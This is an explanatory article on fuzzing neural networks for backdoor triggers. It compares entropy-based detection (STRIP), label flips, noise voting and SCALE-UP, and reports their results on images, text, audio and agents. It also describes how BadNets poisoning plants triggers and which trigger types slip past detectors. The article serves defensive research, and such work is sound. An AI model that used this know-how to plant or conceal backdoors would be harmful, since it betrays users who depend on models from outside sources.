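# Fuzzing neural networks for backdoor triggers: output signals and search costs

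## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does it mean to fuzz a neural network for one?

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that someone has built into the model and that appears only when the input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor may label thousands of test photographs correctly but label any photograph a ship when a particular patch of pixels appears in its corner. Fuzzing is a software testing method in which the tester runs a system on many random or randomly altered inputs and watches for abnormal behaviour. Fuzzing a network for a backdoor means running it on many altered inputs in the hope that one contains the trigger, or something close enough to it to disturb the output.

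Backdoors matter because many organisations use models they did not train, which they download from public repositories, buy from vendors or adapt from someone else's model. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a multi-year programme on backdoors called TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes it as impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on.

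### What a classifier returns, and what a backdoor changes

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of labels. For each label the network computes a score, which can be any number, and the softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the score for label i and n is the number of labels. If the scores for "dog", "cat" and "ship" are 4, 2 and 1, the softmax probabilities are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The label with the largest probability is the top label, and often it is all that a user sees. (The word "probabilities" is a little generous, since a classifier that returns 0.9 need not be right nine times in ten.)

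*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern, trained into a network, that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if an input carries a specific trigger. It also describes the standard way to plant one, BadNets, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017. The attacker picks a target label and a trigger pattern, stamps the pattern onto a random subset of the training images, relabels those images with the target label, and trains the network as usual. The network learns the ordinary task from the untouched images and learns from the stamped ones to associate the pattern with the target label. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack worked on over 99% of triggered inputs (inputs that contain the complete trigger) and did not hurt performance on the rest.

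A backdoor trigger works on almost any image, but only in a model that already contains the backdoor. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an image that someone has altered by a tiny, carefully computed amount so that a normal model gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that such an alteration requires no tampering with the model, but works on one image and fails on others.

Accuracy tests do not reveal the tampering. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor, triggered by rotating the whole image 45 degrees, in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The backdoored classifier labelled 94.66% of ordinary test images correctly, against 94.43% for one they trained without the attack, but it returned the attacker's label for every rotated image.

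That last figure is an attack success rate, the share of test images that get the attacker's chosen label once the trigger is added. Papers differ on whether to include images that already belonged to the target class. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) includes them, so with ten equally common classes even a clean model scores around 10%. The choice hardly matters at high rates. If a trigger converts 95% of the images from the other nine classes, the rate is 95% without the target class and 95.5% with it. According to *DeBackdoor*, most attacks require a rate above 95%.

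Take as a standing example a classifier of 32 by 32 colour images, the size used in CIFAR-10, with ten labels. Each image has 1,024 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. The trigger is a 3 by 3 patch in the bottom right corner, in colours that the attacker chose. It overwrites 27 of the 3,072 numbers, which is less than 1% of the image. In symbols,

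x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where x is the original image, p holds the colours of the patch, and m is a mask that equals 1 at the nine patch pixels and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the attacker's label is "ship". A photograph of a dog comes out as "dog", say with probability 0.93. The same photograph with the patch comes out as "ship", say with probability 0.99. The tester does not know the colours, the position, the size or the target label, and does not know whether there is a patch at all.

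This is an easy case and a very common one in research. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small benchmarks of this sort. Most evaluations also used simple, visible patches as triggers. Results from such tests may not carry over to harder settings. When Abad and colleagues ran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, only one suppressed the backdoor and left the model usable.

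### From crashing programs to questioning networks

Early fuzzers tried to crash programs such as UNIX utilities by feeding them randomly generated inputs. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a modern fuzzer called AFL++ works. The tester supplies a few starting inputs, called seeds, such as ordinary image files for a program that opens images. The fuzzer makes small random changes to a seed, called mutations, and runs the program on the result. Extra code that the fuzzer has inserted into the program records the coverage, meaning which parts of the program each run reaches. If a mutated input reaches a part that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed and mutates it further, so over many rounds the inputs reach deeper into the code. The fuzzer also checks every run with an oracle, a rule that decides whether an output counts as abnormal. Usually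 the rule is that the program crashed.

Seeds and mutation carry over easily to neural networks. In the running example, the seeds are a handful of ordinary photographs, and the tester mutates them by changing some pixels, adding noise or pasting in a random patch. Each altered image the tester runs through the model is one query.

Coverage is harder, because an ordinary image classifier performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every image, so a record of which code ran would look the same for a triggered image as for a clean one. A tester who can inspect the model's internals can look for a substitute. *CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the chain of neurons that contribute most to a prediction, and alters it step by step until it settles on the chain that a trigger would activate. A tester who can see only the outputs has to get any guidance from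 them.

The oracle needs the most rethinking, because a classifier does not crash in a way that a fuzzer can use. It returns ten probabilities and a top label even for random static, a blank square or a photograph of something outside its ten classes. Backdoors in ordinary software raise the same difficulty, since a well-written one does not crash the program, so ROSA compares the program's behaviour on pairs of inputs that should make it behave alike. For a network, the tester has to define "abnormal" from its outputs. The rule might be that a small change to the input changes the top label (a label flip) or moves the probabilities by more than some threshold.

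A single label flip is weak evidence of a backdoor, because a random patch that covers a dog's head may change the label just by hiding part of the dog. A patch that turns a hundred different photographs into "ship" is much stronger evidence, because ordinary obstruction would push different photographs towards different labels. Jin and colleagues base their oracle on this idea. They create one altered input from each clean seed, run the model on all of them, and flag it if more than 50% of the predictions change to the same label.

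Even this kind of rule can give false alarms. Popovic and colleagues searched for triggers in classifiers of handwritten digits, allowing patches as large as 10 by 10 pixels on images of 28 by 28. A patch of that size can redraw the digit, and the success rate of the best patches approached 100% even on models that nobody had attacked. In that test, whenever their method named the wrong target label, it named 8, apparently because other digits are easy to turn into an 8. The TrojAI programme found the same problem on a larger scale. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that attackers could exploit these as well. A positive result from an oracle therefore shows that a pattern reliably controls the output, but not whether somebody planted it.

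### Is the trigger already in the input?

Research on backdoor detection covers two distinct tasks. Input-level detection checks whether an individual input contains a trigger while the model is in use. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a firewall and describes several methods, including STRIP and SCALE-UP, that alter each incoming image and check how consistent the output stays. These methods rely on the trigger being strong enough to keep the model predicting the attacker's label while the rest of the image changes.

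Model-level detection checks whether a model contains a backdoor before anyone uses it. TrojAI concentrated on this task. Reese and colleagues explain that organisations that obtain models from vendors and repositories often cannot see the training data or process, so they can inspect only the finished model. Popovic and colleagues add that the developer of a safety-critical system, such as a self-driving car's traffic-sign classifier, cannot wait until an attack has reached a user.

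For fuzzing, the difference is very large. In input-level detection, if the incoming photograph carries the 3 by 3 patch, the tester already has the complete trigger and needs only enough queries to notice that the model responds oddly when the photograph is altered. In model-level detection, the tester starts with clean photographs and must search for the patch. A signal that separates triggered from clean inputs very well may therefore be of little use to a tester who has no triggered input to measure. Input-level experiments provide some evidence about what happens once a trigger is present, but much less about how to find one.

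### What the tester has to work with

Testers often assume black-box access, meaning that they can run the model and see its outputs but not its weights or internal activations. Abad and colleagues add that a small set of trusted clean inputs is also a standard assumption. The tester needs these as seeds and as a reference for normal behaviour. Popovic and colleagues describe one of the stricter versions, in which the developer has a single copy of the model, a few clean samples and no triggered inputs, and must decide before deployment whether the model is backdoored. They identify only two earlier detectors that work under the same restrictions, AEVA and B3D, and both focus on patch triggers. Popovic and colleagues still assume that the tester knows a few general types of trigger, such as patches and image-wide blends.

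Papers differ in which outputs the tester can see. The defender in *ArcGen* (2025) can read the probability of every class and also knows roughly what kind of data the model was trained on. In the stricter "hard label" setting, the tester gets only the predicted label. This setting is one of the criteria used to compare defences in *STEP* (2026), a paper on audio backdoors. Suppose a random patch matches part of the trigger and raises the probability of "ship" from 0.01 to 0.30, while "dog" stays on top at 0.60. The predicted label is still "dog", so only a tester who can read the probabilities would have a lead to follow.

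Language models complicate this further because they return text rather than a label from a short list. The defender in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) has downloaded a model from a public repository and can only type prompts and read responses. Such a defender does have the model's weights, but usually lacks the original, untampered version to compare them with. In cases like this, the tester uses black-box testing for lack of the equipment to look inside the model.

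### What the 2025 survey claims for fuzzing

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, July 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute in the UK, makes a much broader claim for fuzzing. It mainly covers backdoors that an attacker builds into the structure of a network, where they can survive complete retraining. A short passage on detection describes fuzzing as a randomised method that alters inputs and monitors the outputs for "unexpected spikes in softmax entropy" or abrupt shifts in the predicted probabilities. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the labels. Childress, Collyer and Knapp write that exhaustive fuzzing quickly takes too much computation, particularly for composite triggers, which have several parts that must all be present before the backdoor acts. They conclude that the field needs multi-modal fuzzing, which searches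 over several kinds of input at once, such as an image together with a text prompt.

The passage gives no entropy values, query counts or detection rates. Its only citation for the two output signals is Rance and colleagues' *Augmentation Backdoors*, which presents new attacks and does not discuss fuzzing or entropy. Each claim therefore needs testing against other evidence.

The claim about entropy is doubtful even in the standing example. A "spike" is a rise in entropy, but a backdoor that returns "ship" with probability 0.99 produces low entropy, because almost all the probability is on one label. The claim about how much work the search takes is more plausible. Popovic and colleagues also say that brute-force search is often infeasible, because the possible triggers are combinations of many separate choices. The difficulty depends on the size of the trigger and on what the tester already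 knows about it.

The step to multi-modal fuzzing does not follow from the claim about search effort. If half the trigger is in the image and half in the text, a tester who searches images alone will never find it. A joint search is therefore necessary, but it has more combinations to try. It is practical only if the output changes measurably when one half of the trigger is in place, so that the tester can find the halves one at a time. Childress and colleagues seem to count on something like this when they propose using feedback from earlier inputs to steer the search towards rare internal states. They do not show that such feedback exists for composite triggers, and they note that no public benchmark at the time tested triggers that combine text with images or audio. They also concede that a trigger that barely changes the output may escape both fuzzing and entropy checks.

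## Does output entropy rise or fall when a trigger is present?

Most of the experimental evidence indicates that entropy falls when a complete trigger that works on every input is present, because the trigger makes the output more certain. This supports the approach of STRIP, a widely tested detector that flags inputs with unusually low entropy. Childress and colleagues instead tell testers to look for spikes in softmax entropy. Entropy can rise when only part of the trigger is present, but ordinary damage to an image also raises it.

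### What entropy measures

For a classifier with n labels and softmax probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the Shannon entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Output entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ n bits for n labels, when every label is equally likely. For ten labels, the maximum is about 3.32 bits.

In the running example, the classifier labels the clean photograph "dog" with probability 0.93. If the other nine labels share the remaining 0.07 equally, the entropy is 0.59 bits. With the patch in the corner, the classifier returns "ship" with probability 0.99, and the entropy falls to 0.11 bits under the same assumption. A tester who sees only the second output can't tell that a trigger is present, because a sharp photograph of a real ship may also get 0.99. An entropy detector therefore has to perturb the image and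 check whether the classifier remains certain.

### How STRIP works

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built a detector on this idea. The name is short for "strong intentional perturbation". It performs input-level detection, checking images one at a time as they arrive. The tester needs the softmax probabilities and a small collection of clean images, but no access to the model's internals. The procedure has five steps:

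1. Draw N images at random from the clean collection.
2. Blend the incoming image with each of them, as a weighted sum of the pixel values. This gives N copies that look like double exposures.
3. Run every copy through the model and compute the entropy of each output, H₁ to H_N.
4. Take the average, H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N.
5. Flag the incoming image if H is at or below a threshold.

When a clean photograph of a dog is blended with a truck and, separately, with a frog, the classifier receives a different mixture each time and tends to divide its probability between labels, so the average entropy is high. If the photograph carries the trigger patch, every blended copy still has a fainter version of the patch in the same corner, and the model has learned to predict "ship" when it detects that patch, whatever else the image shows. All N outputs therefore put nearly all their probability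 on "ship", and the average entropy is close to zero. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 8. When they blended the clean digit with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predictions were quite different. When the 8 had a small square in the corner as the trigger, the same four blends were all classified as 7, the attacker's label.

The threshold has to come from clean images alone, because the tester has no triggered ones. Gao and colleagues run clean images through the same procedure, fit a normal distribution to the resulting entropies, and choose what rate of false rejections (clean inputs that the detector flags) they will tolerate. For a 1% rate, the threshold is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, the mean was 0.97 bits and the standard deviation was 0.30, so the threshold is about 0.27 bits (they report 0.28). The tester cannot choose the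 rate of false acceptances (triggered inputs that the detector misses) and cannot measure it without triggered inputs.

The normal distribution is a rough fit at the low end, where the threshold lies. On handwritten digits the mean entropy was 0.196 and the standard deviation 0.074, so a tester who wanted only 0.05% false rejections would get a negative threshold. Entropy is never negative, so the detector would never flag anything.

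### The average entropy is not the entropy of the average

Gao and colleagues describe STRIP as a measure of how random the predicted classes are across the copies, but their formula measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each copy separately.

| Predictions for the two copies | Average of the two entropies (STRIP's score) | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
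| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| (0.50, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

When the copies confidently contradict each other, the averaged prediction is (0.50, 0.50), which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each copy's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. STRIP's score is therefore 0.08 whether the confident copies agree or contradict each other. The entropy of the averaged prediction is high when the copies disagree, but it is also high when every copy is equally unsure. Subtracting STRIP's score from it isolates disagreement. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when all the copies receive the same prediction.

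STRIP works anyway, because a blended image usually makes a classifier unsure as well as inconsistent. But the margin can be thin. The mean of 0.196 bits for clean handwritten digits is about the entropy of a prediction split 97% to 3% between two classes, so the model was very confident about most of the blended digits, even though its answer changed from copy to copy. The score reflected little of that disagreement, which may partly explain why STRIP's image results in the 2019 paper were weakest on digits.

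*TimeGuard* (2026), a later adaptation for forecasting models, avoids the problem by measuring disagreement directly. These models output numbers instead of labels, so there are no class probabilities to take the entropy of. *TimeGuard* blends each input with 100 clean stretches of data and uses the variance of the forecasts across the copies.

### What the 2019 tests found

Gao and colleagues planted backdoors in classifiers for three kinds of image: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and 43 types of German traffic sign (GTSRB). For each combination of dataset and trigger, they tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with N = 100. The attack success rate was 99.86% for the square on MNIST and 100% in the other cases. The table gives the share of triggered images that STRIP missed at each permitted false rejection rate; a dash marks a setting they did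 not report.

| Dataset and trigger | Mean clean entropy (bits) | Missed at 3% false rejections | At 2% | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 1.85% | – |
| MNIST, heart the size of the image | 0.189 | – | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

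The paper's abstract reports an overall false acceptance rate below 1% when the tester permits 1% false rejections. This is true of the average over the five rows, which is 0.37%. The body text states that false acceptances always stay under 1% at this setting, but the paper's own result for the MNIST square is 1.85%, or 37 of the 2,000 triggered digits.

The zeros on CIFAR-10 occur because the entropies of clean and triggered images did not overlap. With the small trigger, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029 bits and the highest of any triggered image was below 0.00000001. With the large trigger, the lowest clean entropy was 0.092 and the highest triggered entropy was 0.005. Gao and colleagues also tried a 70% transparent cartoon image that covered the whole photograph. The gap was then much narrower, with a lowest clean entropy of 0.0035 and a highest triggered entropy of 0.0024.

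STRIP also worked when one model contained several triggers. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers, each leading to a different label. At a 0.5% false rejection rate, STRIP's worst result was for the label "airplane", where it missed 0.1% of triggered images. When all ten triggers led to the same label, it missed none. STRIP was less effective on a weaker network, a shallow CIFAR-10 classifier with about 70% accuracy. At a 1% false rejection rate, it missed 0.6% of triggered images on that network and none on the deeper one.

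Each check needs N extra queries, so it helps to keep N small. Gao and colleagues suggest raising N until the standard deviation of the clean entropies stops changing much, which requires no triggered inputs. On the traffic signs, N = 10 was enough to separate clean from triggered inputs completely. The hardware processed the ten copies together, so preparing and running them took 6.125 milliseconds, against 4.63 for a single prediction. A tester billed per query would still pay for all ten.

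### Text and audio

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to text and sound under the name STRIP-ViTA. It sets the threshold by sorting the entropies of 2,000 clean inputs instead of using a normal distribution. For 1% false rejections, the threshold is the 20th lowest entropy.

Sound clips can be added together much as images can, but overlaying two texts makes no sense, so for text the method replaces a random 70% of the words with words from another text. It chooses the replacements by TF-IDF, a standard score of how important a word is to the text it comes from. The triggers were seven words at fixed positions in 100-word film reviews, ten words at fixed positions in 150-word consumer complaints, and a burst of background-like noise in one-second recordings of spoken digits. The table again shows the share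 of triggered inputs that the detector missed.

| Task and type of network | At 5% false rejections | At 3% | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.10% | 19.9% |
| Consumer complaints, recurrent network | 1.30% | 3.50% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional network | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.10% | 13.1% |
| Spoken digits, network on raw sound | 4.05% | 5.30% | 7.10% | 9.85% |
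| Spoken digits, network on spectrograms | 4.65% | 5.45% | 7.80% | 9.35% |

These results are clearly worse than those on images. At 1% false rejections, STRIP missed almost no triggered photographs but nearly a fifth of the triggered complaints on one network. The abstract's averages at 3% false rejections, 1.1% missed for text and 3.55% for audio, are also more favorable than the detailed results. The three text results at that setting average 1.9%. The audio figure comes from one of the two networks, after Gao and colleagues excluded triggered recordings that had failed to activate the backdoor.

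Leaving those recordings out is defensible, since a trigger that does not work does no harm. It also explains some of the high entropies. Many of the recordings that the threshold missed had failed to trigger the attacker's label, and the model still classified most of these correctly.

For film reviews, which have only two labels, the detector's miss rate depended heavily on where the replacement words came from. When they came from both positive and negative reviews, the detector missed 10.3% of triggered reviews at a 3% false rejection rate. When they came only from reviews with the opposite label to the model's first prediction, it missed 2.05%. Adding praise to a favourable review barely changes the prediction, so a clean review can look as stable as a triggered one.

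The text experiments also contain evidence about incomplete triggers, though Gao and colleagues do not point it out. If the method replaces 70 of 100 words at random, the chance that all seven trigger words survive in a given copy is about 1 in 8,000, and on average only about two survive. The detector still found low entropy for most triggered reviews, so fragments of the trigger must have been enough to lower it.

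Even on images, the detector did much worse in one of the extended tests. It missed no triggered images on the four image backdoors that Gao and colleagues planted themselves. The weaker result was on a publicly available traffic-sign model from the Neural Cleanse project. That model's trigger is a white square of 2 by 2 pixels, and the attack succeeded 97.44% of the time. The detector missed 7.30% of triggered images at a 3% false rejection rate and 5.95% at 5%.

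### Triggers that do not survive the blending

STRIP depends on a trigger that works on any input and keeps working after heavy blending. The original STRIP paper includes a backdoor that works only on some inputs. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to label images from seven of the ten classes, such as dogs and cats, as "horse" when the trigger was present. The attack success rate was 98.20% on those seven classes but only 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. This backdoor depends on the image's content as well as the patch, and blending changes that content. Clean and triggered images still had visibly different entropy distributions, but a tester would need triggered examples to use the difference. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers under its normal assumptions.

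Facial expressions are harder still. Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020), in *FaceHack*, planted backdoors in face-recognition models with triggers such as a natural smile, raised eyebrows or a photo filter that makes a face look older. They then ran STRIP at 1% false rejections:

| Trigger | Share of triggered images that STRIP caught |
|---|---|
| Four photo filters (older, younger, make-up, smile) | 0% each |
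| Natural smile | 0% |
| Arched eyebrows | 20% |
| Narrowed eyes | 20% |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% |

The rates for natural expressions are all multiples of 10%, which suggests a small test set, so the differences between 0%, 20% and 30% mean little, but the overall failure is hard to dismiss. Trigger size does not explain it, since STRIP easily detected a cartoon that covered the whole photograph. Sarkar and colleagues point out that their triggers also vary from face to face. A smile is a slightly different set of pixels on each person, and blending the face with a second one can blur it away. The filters also caused only one chosen person to be misclassified as another, while STRIP assumes a trigger that works on everyone.

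An attacker who knows about STRIP can train the model so that blended triggered images and blended clean images have similar entropies. Gao and colleagues reply that the clean entropies then no longer follow a normal distribution and rise above 3 bits, which is itself a warning. This check is somewhat useful because a tester can do it without any triggered inputs, but honest training can also raise entropies. In *Like Oil and Water* (2025), models trained to perform evenly across different groups of data gave unconfident outputs for every kind of input, so no entropy threshold caught the triggered inputs without also catching clean ones. High entropy on clean images is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

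Several evaluations from 2026 show how much depends on the type of trigger:

- **Computer-operating agents.** *IDEA* (2026) tested STRIP on AI agents that operate software through its graphical interface. It set the threshold on 1,000 clean steps and then tested 1,000 new clean steps and 1,000 triggered ones for each backdoored model. STRIP caught 93.7% of patch triggers with 1.1% false alarms, but at most 16.9% of any other kind, including pop-up windows.
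- **Radio signals.** In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026), the trigger was a distortion from the transmitter's own amplifier. The entropies of clean and triggered signals overlapped, and detection confidence stayed below 54%.
- **Image segmentation.** A segmentation model labels every pixel instead of the whole image, so *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) replaced the single entropy value with a map of entropies, one per pixel. On 250 clean and 250 triggered images it judged the method ineffective.
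- **Speech.** *STEP* distinguishes triggers that add a sound to a recording from triggers that transform the whole recording, for example by simulating the acoustics of a room. Its explanation for the failure of earlier detectors is that the unusual stability they look for is missing in transformation-based triggers and in ones based on meaning.

Patch triggers keep entropy low in these comparisons because a patch sits in one place and survives when something else covers the rest of the image, whereas a distortion spread over the whole input changes along with the input. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) found that triggered inputs had clearly lower entropy when the trigger nearly always worked, but that this separation disappeared for triggers that worked less often. Strong perturbation quickly disabled those less reliable triggers. Gao and colleagues had anticipated this and argued that an attacker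 who weakens the trigger to escape detection loses much of the reason for planting it. That holds for an attacker who needs the trigger to work every time, but not for one who can try again.

### Can entropy spike?

The survey's only citation for entropy spikes is the attack paper by Rance and colleagues, which cannot settle the question because its results are accuracy figures, and accuracy depends only on the top label. A rotated image classified as the attacker's class counts the same whether that class has probability 0.99, where entropy is very low, or 0.40, where it may be high. The survey is also inconsistent, because a later section on monitoring models in use recommends "STRIP-style entropy checks", which look for a fall. Later versions of these checks also look for a fall. *SpeechGuard* (2026), a detector for speech recognition, flags a recording when its entropy drops below a threshold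 set from clean recordings.

Entropy must rise partway through, however, if a tester gradually fades the patch into the dog photograph, from invisible to opaque. An ordinary network's probabilities change continuously with the pixel values, and the top label changes from "dog" to "ship", so at some point two labels must tie for first place. Neither can then have a probability above 0.5. When no probability exceeds 0.5, every term −log₂ pᵢ in the average is at least 1, so the entropy is at least 1 bit. The entropy therefore starts at 0.59 bits, rises to at least 1, and ends at 0.11.

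This rise is real but of limited use to a fuzzer. The same tie between classes occurs when a photograph of a dog is gradually changed into one of a real ship, even in a model with no backdoor. The rise may also cover only a narrow range of patch strengths, which a fuzzer that pastes in opaque patches would miss. A backdoor built into the network's structure as an on-off branch, the kind that Childress and colleagues mainly write about, need not change the output continuously.

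The experiments give only faint signs of such a rise. When Gao and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 trigger more transparent, the highest entropy of any triggered image rose from 0.017 bits at 80% transparency to 0.62 at 90%, well above the detection threshold of 0.22. But only 0.10% of triggered images escaped detection at 90%, so most still had low entropy. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found no spike in a language model whose trigger was the length of the input. Entropy stayed near the clean level while the perturbed copies were too short to activate the trigger, then fell as more of them reached the required length.

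The larger problem with treating a rise in entropy as a sign of a backdoor is that images without a trigger can also produce high entropy. In the CIFAR-10 tests, blends of clean photographs averaged about 1 bit. Fuzzing constantly produces damaged and mixed images, so an oracle that flagged high entropy would mostly flag images that are hard to recognise.

A fuzzer can get more out of entropy by pasting the same candidate patch onto many different clean photographs and keeping the two kinds of average apart. Take 100 photographs, ten from each class, and suppose the classifier gives each correct label a probability of 0.93. Suppose also that a half-matching patch moves a typical photograph to 0.60 for its own label and 0.30 for "ship", leaving photographs of ships unchanged, while the complete trigger gives "ship" 0.99 on all of them. Spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other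 labels gives these entropies in bits:

| | No patch | Half-matching patch | Complete trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy per photograph | 0.59 | 1.50 | 0.11 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 3.32 | 2.96 | 0.11 |

The half-matching patch makes each photograph harder to classify, so the average entropy rises, which is the spike that the survey describes. A random patch that hides part of each object would have the same effect. But the half-matching patch also pushes every photograph towards the same label, so the averaged prediction becomes more concentrated and its entropy falls. A random patch would not cause this fall unless it happened to favour one label. The fall from 3.32 to 2.96 is small and depends on numbers chosen for the illustration. The two STRIP papers do not show how large the fall would be in a real model, because they measured entropy on inputs that already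 contained a trigger, not during a search for an unknown one.

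## What can label flips and probability shifts show that entropy cannot?

Entropy does not depend on which label the model favours. A prediction of 0.99 for "dog" has the same entropy as one of 0.99 for "ship", so a tester who records only entropy cannot see that a patch has changed the prediction from one to the other. Label flips and abrupt shifts in confidence, the other signs that Childress and colleagues name, show which label the output moved toward and whether many different inputs moved toward the same one.

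### A flip means opposite things in the two settings

In input-level detection, an incoming image is suspicious if its label never flips, however strongly the tester alters the image, because a working backdoor makes a triggered image's label harder to change. In model-level detection, a candidate pattern is suspicious if adding it to many different clean images flips them to the same label, as a backdoor trigger would.

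A tester can also combine the two tests. The method in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) copies part of a suspect image and pastes it onto several clean images. If the copied part contains the trigger, the model should assign the attacker's label to all of them. The suspect image supplies the candidate pattern, so the tester does not have to search for one.

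### Restoring the right label by majority vote

Noise can also correct a prediction. Sarkar, Alkindi and Maniatakos (2020), in *Backdoor Suppression in Neural Networks using Input Fuzzing and Majority Voting*, make several copies of each incoming image, add random noise to each, run them all through the model and return the most common label. The method does not flag suspicious inputs. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) classifies it as blind removal because it treats triggered and clean inputs alike.

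The vote helps only if the noise destroys the trigger before it destroys the rest of the image. Sarkar and colleagues expect this because a triggered image has many genuine features and only a few malicious ones. To choose the noise, they invent dummy triggers, such as a dot, plot the model's accuracy on images with these triggers as the noise grows, and keep the settings that suppress most of the dummies. For this step, the tester would have to build a model that responds to the dummy triggers. After that, the method needs only predicted labels. It improved accuracy on images with unknown triggers by 91.8% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10, and took at most 4.2 milliseconds with the copies running in parallel.

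STRIP assumes the reverse, that the trigger survives disturbance better than the picture around it. Both assumptions can hold for the same patch, probably because the two methods disturb the image differently. Blending leaves a faint copy of the patch in place, while separate noise on each pixel scrambles its colours.

Triggers that cover much of the image are harder to suppress with noise. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar and colleagues chose the noise that best suppressed each facial trigger, which a real tester could not do, and then measured accuracy on clean faces. For the filter that makes people look younger, the noise restored every correct label, but accuracy on clean faces fell from about 94% to 54%. The make-up filter gave the best compromise, with 63% of labels restored and clean accuracy down from 93% to 71%. For natural expressions such as a smile, the noise restored at most 20% of labels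 and left clean accuracy between 22% and 26%.

### Scaling up the pixel values

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, use labels to raise an alarm. They multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, cap the results at the maximum, and run the five copies through the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying by 11 pushes every value above 0.09 to the maximum, so the photograph washes out. The score is the scaled prediction consistency:

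SPC = (number of scaled copies with the same label as the original) / (number of scaled copies)

The tester flags the image if the score is above a threshold. This method needs only predicted labels, and its simplest version needs no clean images.

The idea came from an experiment on CIFAR-10. In backdoored models, confidence in the original label fell for clean images as the pixel values grew, but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. In clean models, it fell for both. Guo and colleagues also prove that a simplified model, a form of kernel regression, keeps predicting the attacker's label under any amount of scaling as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Attackers usually poison a much smaller share, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

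The table shows their CIFAR-10 results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP, no clean images | SCALE-UP, 100 clean images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Patch with unchanged training labels | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.954 |
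| Patch that varies in place and appearance | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 0.671 | 0.816 | 0.830 |
| Image warping (WaNet) | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.925 |
| Pattern specific to each image (ISSBA) | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

SCALE-UP uses only labels, yet it roughly matches STRIP, which needs the probabilities, on patches and does much better on the other triggers. Images from some classes keep their label under scaling more often than others, so clean images from those classes cause false alarms. The clean images in the last column correct for this difference by supplying the mean and standard deviation of clean scores in the predicted class, but the correction improved the results only slightly.

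A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable detector. With five copies, the score can take only six values. If more than 1% of clean images get the top score, no image can exceed a threshold that keeps false alarms to 1%. *IDEA* reports this problem with agents that operate software. The threshold equalled the maximum score for every backdoored model, so SCALE-UP never raised an alarm. *InstantForget* (2026) also reports an unusable threshold on images, even with 10% false alarms allowed.

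The method also depends on how the model treats its input. *STEP* found that the method had an AUROC of about 50% on seven audio backdoors. The paper argues that amplifying the input strengthens the trigger in image models, which normalise all inputs by the same fixed amounts, but not in audio models. If a model first adjusts each recording to a standard volume, this cancels the amplification, so every copy keeps its label whether or not it contains the trigger.

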